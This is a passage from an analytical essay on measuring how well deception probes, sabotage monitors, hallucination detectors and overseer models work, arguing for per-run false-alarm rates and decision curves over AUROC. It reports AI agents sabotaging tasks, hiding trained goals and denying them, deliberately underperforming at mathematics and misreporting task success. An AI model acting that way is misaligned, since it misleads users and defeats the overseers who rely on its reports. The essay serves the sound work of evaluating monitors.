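These figures are probably too high, because a probe that wrongly flags one turn of a run is likely to flag others in the same run, so false alarms cluster in a few runs. The AUROC also gives a rough upper limit. At the 1% threshold, the probe misses 30 of the 37 deceptive runs, so every honest run it flags scores higher than those 30. If the AUROC of 0.979 compares whole runs by the same scores, the probe can't have flagged more than about 3% of honest runs at this threshold, or about 5% at the 2% threshold.

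The difference matters to an operator because it changes the share of flags that are correct. Suppose that 2% of runs are deceptive and the operator uses the 2% threshold. About 19% of the probe's flags are correct if it flags 5% of honest runs, but only 4% are correct if it flags 28% of them. Zhang and colleagues could settle the question by reporting how many honest runs had at least one flag.

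Hollinsworth and colleagues calculate both rates per step, which is consistent, but an operator can't tell from them how many runs a detector would interrupt. Runs on BashArena average about 66 steps, so a false positive rate of 1% per step could cause false alarms in up to 48% of honest runs if errors are independent. Recall is also higher per run than per step. Sabotage runs on BashArena average more than 30 harmful steps, and catching any one of them may be enough to stop the agent, although a late flag may come after the damage.

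The simplest solution is to score each honest run by its highest-scoring turn and set the threshold on those run scores. This requires many honest runs, because even a detector that flagged none of 295 honest runs could still have a false positive rate of about 1% per run.

### What a net-benefit claim would need

A detector's precision depends on the base rate of deception, which varies between agents. Under the pressures in *AgentDecept*, the share of runs judged deceptive ranged from 0 of 472 for Claude Opus 5 to 114 of 459 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the same detector could have very different precision on these two agents. These rates are also a poor guide to ordinary use, because the researchers designed the tasks to tempt agents into deception. The study of real coding sessions described earlier found severe misreporting of success in about 2% of them. Deliberate sabotage may be thousands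 of times rarer.

**Realistic positive cases.** The agents in SHADE-Arena and BashArena sabotage tasks because they are instructed to. Cooney and colleagues tested whether detectors that work on instructed lies also work on lies learned in training. They trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender, and to deny it when asked. The median AUROC of Apollo's kind of probe fell from 0.91 on instructed lies to 0.75 on these models.

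The thresholds transferred even worse. Cooney and colleagues trained a probe on the follow-up question "did you lie?", and it also had a median AUROC of 0.75 on these models. With thresholds set on ordinary answers, its true positive rate was typically about 30 percentage points higher than its false positive rate, compared with 4 points for Apollo's kind of probe. Lies that emerge without anyone intending them could differ from both instructed and trained lies.

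Studies differ on what counts as deception. Zhang and colleagues count any seriously misleading report, whatever the model believes. Cooney and colleagues count only statements that the model believes to be false, which is much harder to establish. They used another model to check the answer key for a widely used set of lies about hazardous science. That model's answer differed from the official one in 34% of the cases labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. If the official answer is wrong, a statement labelled as a lie may be true.

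Mistakes like these can greatly reduce measured recall at a low false positive rate. Suppose a detector separates lies from honest answers perfectly, but 2% of the answers labelled honest are really lies. Its measured AUROC is 0.99. At a measured false positive rate of 1%, it can flag only half of these mislabelled lies, and because they score like any other lies, its recall falls to 50%. Low recall at a 1% false positive rate can therefore reflect bad labels as well as a bad detector. In *AgentDecept*, the labels come from three votes by Gemini 3.8 Flash, which was also one of the agents under test.

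The response to a flag on a false report could be to ask the user to check whether the emails are gone, or to cancel hours of correct work. Zhang and colleagues leave how to act on their probe's flags to future research. Cooney and colleagues distinguish between using a lie detector as one of several tools for investigating a model and using it to support a confident claim that the model has no hidden goal. Investigators can tolerate many errors in the first use because they will look for other evidence. In the second, a missed lie could lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

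### A decision curve for an unknown base rate

An operator can still use these studies by drawing decision curves for several base rates. At a 1% false positive rate on Qwen3.5-397B, EFC catches more harmful steps than Haiku, so it is the better choice whatever the base rate and however many false alarms a catch is worth. Those two quantities do affect whether EFC is worth using at all. If one step in 1,000 is harmful, acting on its flags does more good than harm when a catch is worth more than about 14 false alarms. If one step in 10,000 is harmful, a catch has to be worth more than about 137.

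For Nemotron-3 Ultra, even the choice between detectors depends on the base rate. Suppose that each flag pauses the agent until someone has checked the step. The table shows how many false alarms a catch must be worth for each policy to have the highest net benefit, using the recall figures above:

| Assumed share of harmful steps | Check nothing | Use the linear probe | Use Haiku | Check every step |
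|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Below 2 | 2 to 11 | 11 to 850 | Above 850 |
| 0.1% | Below 22 | 22 to 115 | 115 to 8,600 | Above 8,600 |
| 0.01% | Below 219 | 219 to 1,150 | 1,150 to 86,000 | Above 86,000 |

An operator who thinks catching one harmful step is worth 50 false alarms should use Haiku if 1% of steps are harmful, the probe if 0.1% are, and neither if 0.01% are. An operator who thinks it is worth 2,000 should check every step at 1% and use Haiku at 0.1% or 0.01%. These results are much more informative than a pair of AUROCs, and they show that a better estimate of the base rate could change the decision.

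The table treats every harmful step as a separate catch and ignores computing costs. Its most doubtful assumption is that the error rates for instructed sabotage carry over to whatever real agents do.

### Whether AUROC suits early research

AUROC measures ranking well in general, and there is also a good argument for using it at this stage. Researchers often want to know whether a model's activations contain any sign of deception. Even when they do, recall at a fixed false positive rate can be low for other reasons, such as a few wrong labels or a misplaced threshold. Many datasets are also too small to measure a false positive rate of 1%.

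AUROC has led to useful findings. Natarajan and colleagues tested Apollo's kind of probe on ten deception datasets with Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model. The probe's average AUROC was 0.69, and on one dataset it was 0.37, which is worse than chance. But probes trained on part of a dataset and tested on the rest reached at least 0.99 on nine of the ten. The activations therefore differ between honest and deceptive answers, but the general probe often misses the difference. Moustafa and colleagues found a similar gap on a larger model, where the average AUROC was 0.93 for probes trained within each dataset and 0.47 for ordinary linear probes trained on other data.

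Hollinsworth and colleagues used AUROC to study lies that no text monitor could detect. They took seven models that Cooney and colleagues had trained to have a hidden goal and deny it, and trained an eighth themselves. They compared the models' false denials with truthful denials of other goals. The AUROC was above 0.90 for five of the eight models but only 0.63 for one that deliberately does badly at mathematics. Further tests suggested that this model may not believe it has the hidden goal unless the conversation contains an example of the behaviour. With recall alone, it would have been harder to tell whether the signal was missing or the threshold was badly placed.

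The argument no longer works when a paper compares detectors for use or recommends one. Hollinsworth and colleagues recommend that developers monitor any potentially risky model with probes. The probes' recall at a 1% false positive rate supports this better than their AUROCs, which are nearly equal to those of the best text monitors. They also warn that false positives may be a problem in realistic use. Natarajan and colleagues advise organisations to choose probes for the kinds of deception they worry about most. This seems right, but an organisation also needs to know how often each probe flags its honest traffic, especially as earlier work found that such probes often flag fiction and role-play. The same probe could raise far more false alarms on a chatbot with many users who write stories than on a coding agent.

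If researchers publish the score, label and run of every turn, an operator can calculate false alarms per run and draw a decision curve using its own base rate and its own exchange rate between false alarms and missed deception. Researchers then don't have to choose these values for their readers.

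## Error detectors

Error detectors look for false or unsupported answers and for flawed work, such as a recommendation that breaks one of the user's requirements. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman et al., 2025) divides hallucinations into those that contradict or invent real-world facts and those that depart from the user's instructions, the supplied text or the answer's own reasoning. A common kind of detector measures the model's uncertainty, for example by how much its answers to the same question differ, and flags an answer when the uncertainty passes a threshold.

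Errors are far more common than misuse or sabotage. On hard factual questions, a model can be wrong more often than right. Labels are also easier to get, because many questions have a known answer, which a language model can compare with the response. A false alarm seldom does much harm, since the usual action is to abstain, warn the reader or check again. Plausible thresholds are therefore closer to 10% or 50% than to 0.1%, and more of the ROC curve is relevant than for a misuse monitor. AUROC is somewhat more defensible here as a result, but utility is also easier to measure, because a few hundred labelled answers already contain many errors.

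### Hallucination benchmarks and AUROC

AUROC is the main metric in several 2026 benchmarks. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare 16 detectors on 17 datasets, which range from trivia to code and the use of software tools. GPT-4o-mini labels each response as correct, hallucinated or abstaining, and the abstentions are left out. *OpenHalDet* reports computing time separately from the main ranking and finds that gathering evidence, such as extra sampled answers, often takes up most of that time.

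*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested six detectors on 600 answers from four small models. The best had an AUROC of 0.688 across all answers, and three gave correct answers higher suspicion scores than hallucinated ones. The hallucination rate differed 37-fold between subject areas, which makes an AUROC across all of them hard to interpret. If 2% of answers were wrong in one area and 74% in another of equal size, a detector that only recognised the subject would have an AUROC of 0.88, even though it couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones within either area.

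A high AUROC can also come from how researchers built the benchmark. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detection methods on six datasets and found that four of the datasets put the correct answer in the prompt. A baseline that only compares the wording of the hallucinated and correct answers, without using the model, had an AUROC of 0.98 on one of these four datasets, HaluEval, and between 0.69 and 0.89 on the other three.

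The wording baseline did no better than chance on HaluBench and RAGTruth, the two datasets where models wrote their answers freely. Two probes trained on labelled examples still reached about 0.91 on HaluBench. Every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, where answers should follow supplied documents. If those figures come from the 100 of 500 RAGTruth answers that the researchers held out for testing, chance alone could move each by about 0.12, so the test could have missed a weak signal.

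Hussain and Kantarcioglu use AUROC as their primary metric because it needs no threshold and doesn't depend on the share of hallucinations, which varies between their datasets. That is reasonable for their question, and another metric wouldn't have solved the problem they found, because the wording baseline would also have had an excellent net benefit on HaluEval.

### Points for answering

A model can also act on its own uncertainty by declining to answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that most benchmarks discourage this. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only raise the score. The paper proposes stating a confidence target t in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses t/(1−t) points, and an abstention scores 0. The penalty is 1 point for a target of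 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%.

By the same reasoning as for flags, answering then pays exactly when the chance of being right is above t. Over N questions, the average score is

right answers/N − wrong answers/N × t/(1 − t).

This is the formula for net benefit, with answering as the action, right answers as true positives, and wrong answers as false positives.

For an error detector the positive case is a wrong answer, so the threshold probability for withholding one is 1 − t. With a confidence target of 90%, the detector should withhold any answer that has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. The two calculations are linked by

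score with the detector = score without it + t/(1 − t) × net benefit of its flags.

The detector with the higher net benefit therefore always gives the higher score.

The same team tested this kind of scoring on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and otherwise abstained. o4-mini is more accurate, but GPT-5-mini has the higher net benefit once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 8% of the credit for a right one. With a confidence target of 50%, GPT-5-mini scores −0.05 and o4-mini −0.56, so a user with that target would do better with a model that never answered than with either.

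However, nobody had told either model about a penalty. The 2026 paper recommends stating the scoring rule in the question so that a model can adjust how often it abstains. When told that there was no penalty for wrong answers, GPT-5-mini answered nearly every question and overtook o4-mini in accuracy, with 21.8% against 20.2%.

Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple error detector on four larger models. Each model answered twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed, and the system abstained if they did not. Subtracting their published scores shows what the detector withheld when the question stated no scoring rule:

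| Model | Wrong answers withheld per 100 questions | Right answers withheld per 100 questions | Worthwhile if a wrong answer costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19 | 10 | 0.5 right answers |
| GPT-5 | 30 | 7 | 0.2 right answers |
| Grok 4 | 32 | 13 | 0.4 right answers |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 3 | 0.3 right answers |

The detector lowers the accuracy of all four models, so a developer who chose by accuracy would reject it. But it improves the net benefit for anyone who thinks a wrong answer is at least half as bad as a right one is good.

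When the models were given the scoring rule, the technique helped at every penalty, including zero. The result at zero is less impressive because the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers in that case instead of abstaining. Without the technique, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they answered too often even with the rule stated.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge one weakness of stated targets, which is that users rarely give a confidence threshold in real prompts. The operator has to choose one for them. Testing at several penalties is still useful because it gives several points on a decision curve.

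Calibration error can't replace such a score, as Kalai and colleagues also point out, because it is zero for a model that always answers wrongly and reports 0% confidence.

### The risk-coverage curve

Researchers who study selective answering usually plot a **risk-coverage curve**. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. The system answers the least suspicious cases first, so with a good detector, risk starts low and rises to the model's overall error rate at full coverage.

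For example, suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 200 are wrong, and two detectors sort them by suspicion:

| Suspicion score | Answers | Wrong answers, Detector C | Wrong answers, Detector D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 400 | 8 | 0 |
| Low | 300 | 27 | 21 |
| High | 200 | 75 | 99 |
| Highest | 100 | 90 | 80 |

The area under the risk-coverage curve is a common summary, and a smaller area is better. The area is 0.053 for C and 0.039 for D. D also has the higher AUROC, 0.92 compared with 0.89 for C.

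Two users might see these answers. One is chatting casually and would accept any answer that is more likely right than wrong, a confidence target of 50%. The other is asking a medical question and wants to be at least 90% sure. These are the total scores:

| Coverage | Risk, C | Risk, D | Casual chat, C | Casual chat, D | Medical query, C | Medical query, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.0% | 0% | 384 | 400 | 320 | 400 |
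| 70% | 5.0% | 3.0% | 630 | 658 | 350 | 490 |
| 90% | 12.2% | 13.3% | 680 | 660 | −200 | −300 |
| 100% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 600 | 600 | −1,000 | −1,000 |

With Detector C, the system should answer 90% of questions in the casual chat but only 70% of medical questions. Detector D is better for medical questions, but C is better for the chat because more of the answers C withholds at 90% coverage are wrong. Neither the area nor AUROC shows that the better detector depends on the use.

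The area is the average risk over all coverage levels from 0 to 100%, weighted equally, just as AUROC is the average true positive rate over all false positive rates. It includes coverage levels that few people would use, such as answering only one question in ten. It also depends on how often the model is wrong. Even a perfect detector would have an area of 0.021 here, and a more accurate model would lower the area without any improvement in the detector. Detectors compared by this area should therefore be tested on the same answers.

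### Decision models as judges

Real detectors can differ in the same way. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) compared five decision models, which choose between fixed verdicts and give a probability for each, with OpenAI's text-generating model GPT-6 Sol. The test covered 9,852 items and five types of hallucination. One type was answers that the supplied documents don't support. To test for it, they used 2,675 answers from RAGTruth, 943 of which were hallucinated.

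Flag-rate bias is the share of answers a judge flags minus the share that are truly hallucinated. For this type, it follows from the published error rates:

| Judge | Hallucinations missed | Supported answers flagged | Balanced accuracy | Flag-rate bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity's decision model | 31.5% | 3.2% | 82.7% | −9 points |
| Jev | 20.6% | 14.4% | 82.5% | +2 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 5.9% | 28.8% | 82.7% | +17 points |

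These judges have nearly the same balanced accuracy. They also score far better than chance on the dataset where every method in *PARALLAX* failed. Judges that compare an answer with its source can apparently find errors that detectors based on the model's own signals miss.

The flag-rate bias shows that Perplexity's model flags answers less often than they are wrong, and that GPT-6 Sol flags them more often. But a bias of zero isn't necessarily best. Jev's bias is close to zero because its misses and false alarms nearly cancel out, and a user who considers misses much worse than false alarms should want a positive bias.

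The two users from the previous example would choose different judges. In the casual chat, withholding a wrong answer is worth one right answer, and for the medical query it is worth nine. The table gives net benefit in catches per 1,000 answers, first at the benchmark's base rate and then at 5%, assuming the same error rates:

| Share of answers hallucinated | Policy | Casual chat | Medical query |
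|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | Perplexity's model | 221 | 239 |
| 35% | GPT-6 Sol | 145 | 311 |
| 35% | Flag everything | −295 | 281 |
| 5% | Perplexity's model | 4 | 31 |
| 5% | GPT-6 Sol | −227 | 17 |
| 5% | Flag everything | −900 | −56 |

At the benchmark's base rate, Perplexity's model is better for the chat and GPT-6 Sol is better for the medical query. GPT-6 Sol costs about $4 per 1,000 answers and Perplexity's model about 3 cents, but the difference is only about 6 cents for each extra hallucination GPT-6 Sol catches in the medical case. If only 5% of answers are hallucinated, Perplexity's model is better in both cases, and GPT-6 Sol would be better only if catching one hallucination were worth more than about 19 false alarms.

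An important limitation of these figures is that Liu and colleagues count an answer as flagged when its probability of being hallucinated is above 50%. That threshold suits the chat but not the medical query. A medical operator could lower the threshold of Perplexity's model to catch more errors. AUROC would help to show whether lowering it is promising, and a decision curve would help to show whether doing so is worthwhile.

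Calibration shows how far the stated probabilities can be trusted when moving the threshold. Averaged over the hallucination types, GPT-6 Sol had an expected calibration error of 0.157, compared with 0.083 to 0.136 for four of the decision models. Its median calibration slope was 0.36, where 1 means the predictions have the right spread. With that slope and no other bias, a stated probability of 99% corresponds to a true probability of about 84%. The slope for Perplexity's model was around 0.55, so a medical operator who wants to act on a true risk of 10% or more would need to flag answers with a stated risk of about 2% or more. That correction may not carry over to other material, because the dataset explained 58% of the variation in the decision models' overconfidence and the model explained 15%.

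A good slope doesn't make a judge useful at the default threshold. Cloudflare's model, clef, had a median slope of 0.96 but missed 60% of the hallucinations in RAGTruth. Because it flagged only 3% of supported answers, a lower threshold might help.

Liu and colleagues also tried passing uncertain cases from one decision model to another. On RAGTruth, Perplexity's model decided 80% of cases and Jev decided the rest, which raised balanced accuracy to 84.6% at about 1% of GPT-6 Sol's cost. However, they used balanced accuracy to choose how many cases to pass on, and at this base rate it counts one miss as much as about 1.8 false alarms. A medical operator would need to choose that number again using a different weight for misses.

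Average recall may also overstate how well a judge catches isolated mistakes, which could be as serious as a wrong dose in a medical answer. Perplexity's model caught 96% of RAGTruth answers with three or more marked errors, but only 57% of those with one.

### Overseers that reject correct work

Some organisations have one language model check another's work. The checker, or overseer, often sees a trace, which is the other model's account of the steps it took. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether longer traces make overseers too trusting. Five models judged restaurant recommendations that either met all of a user's requirements or broke exactly one. When a recommendation broke one, the customer reviews shown to the overseer always included evidence of the error.

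Fuller traces made the overseers more suspicious. When the reviews didn't name the restaurant they described, the pooled results were:

| | No trace | Detailed trace |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed work missed | 1.4% | 0% |
| Correct work rejected | 39% | 60% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 70% |
| Total cost per 1,000 items if a miss costs 1 false alarm | 202 | 300 |
| Total cost per 1,000 items if a miss costs 15 false alarms | 300 | 300 |
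| Total cost per 1,000 items if a miss costs 50 false alarms | 545 | 300 |

The calculation assumes that half of the work is flawed. At that rate, the detailed trace prevents 7 misses but adds 105 false alarms per 1,000 items, so it is worth using only if a miss does more than about 15 times as much harm as a false alarm. If 10% of the work is flawed, that threshold rises to 135 times.

The break-even figure of 15 is very uncertain because the 1.4% miss rate comes from about four missed errors in 285 judgements. Even if those judgements were independent and the detailed trace prevented every miss, the break-even point could be from about 6 to 55. The judgements also come from only 19 tasks, which adds to the uncertainty. Because the evidence was always visible, the study can't show whether a detailed trace would help or hurt when errors are harder to find.

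Chen and colleagues find that detailed traces make overseers more willing to reject work but leave their ability to tell good work from bad about the same. They use signal detection theory to separate the two, because accuracy alone would suggest that the ability gets worse. The finding suggests changing the threshold or the input instead of buying a more capable model.

One such change is to label each review with the restaurant it describes. With the fullest trace, this reduced Qwen3-Next-80B's false rejection rate from 96% to 65%. Removing the trace is another option, and costs nothing. It would be harder to reduce this model's false rejections by raising the threshold, because its stated confidence was nearly the same when it wrongly rejected correct work (94.4 out of 100 on average) as when it rightly accepted it (94.9). Two Claude Opus models were much less affected by the traces, so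 choosing a different overseer could prevent more false alarms than adjusting this one.
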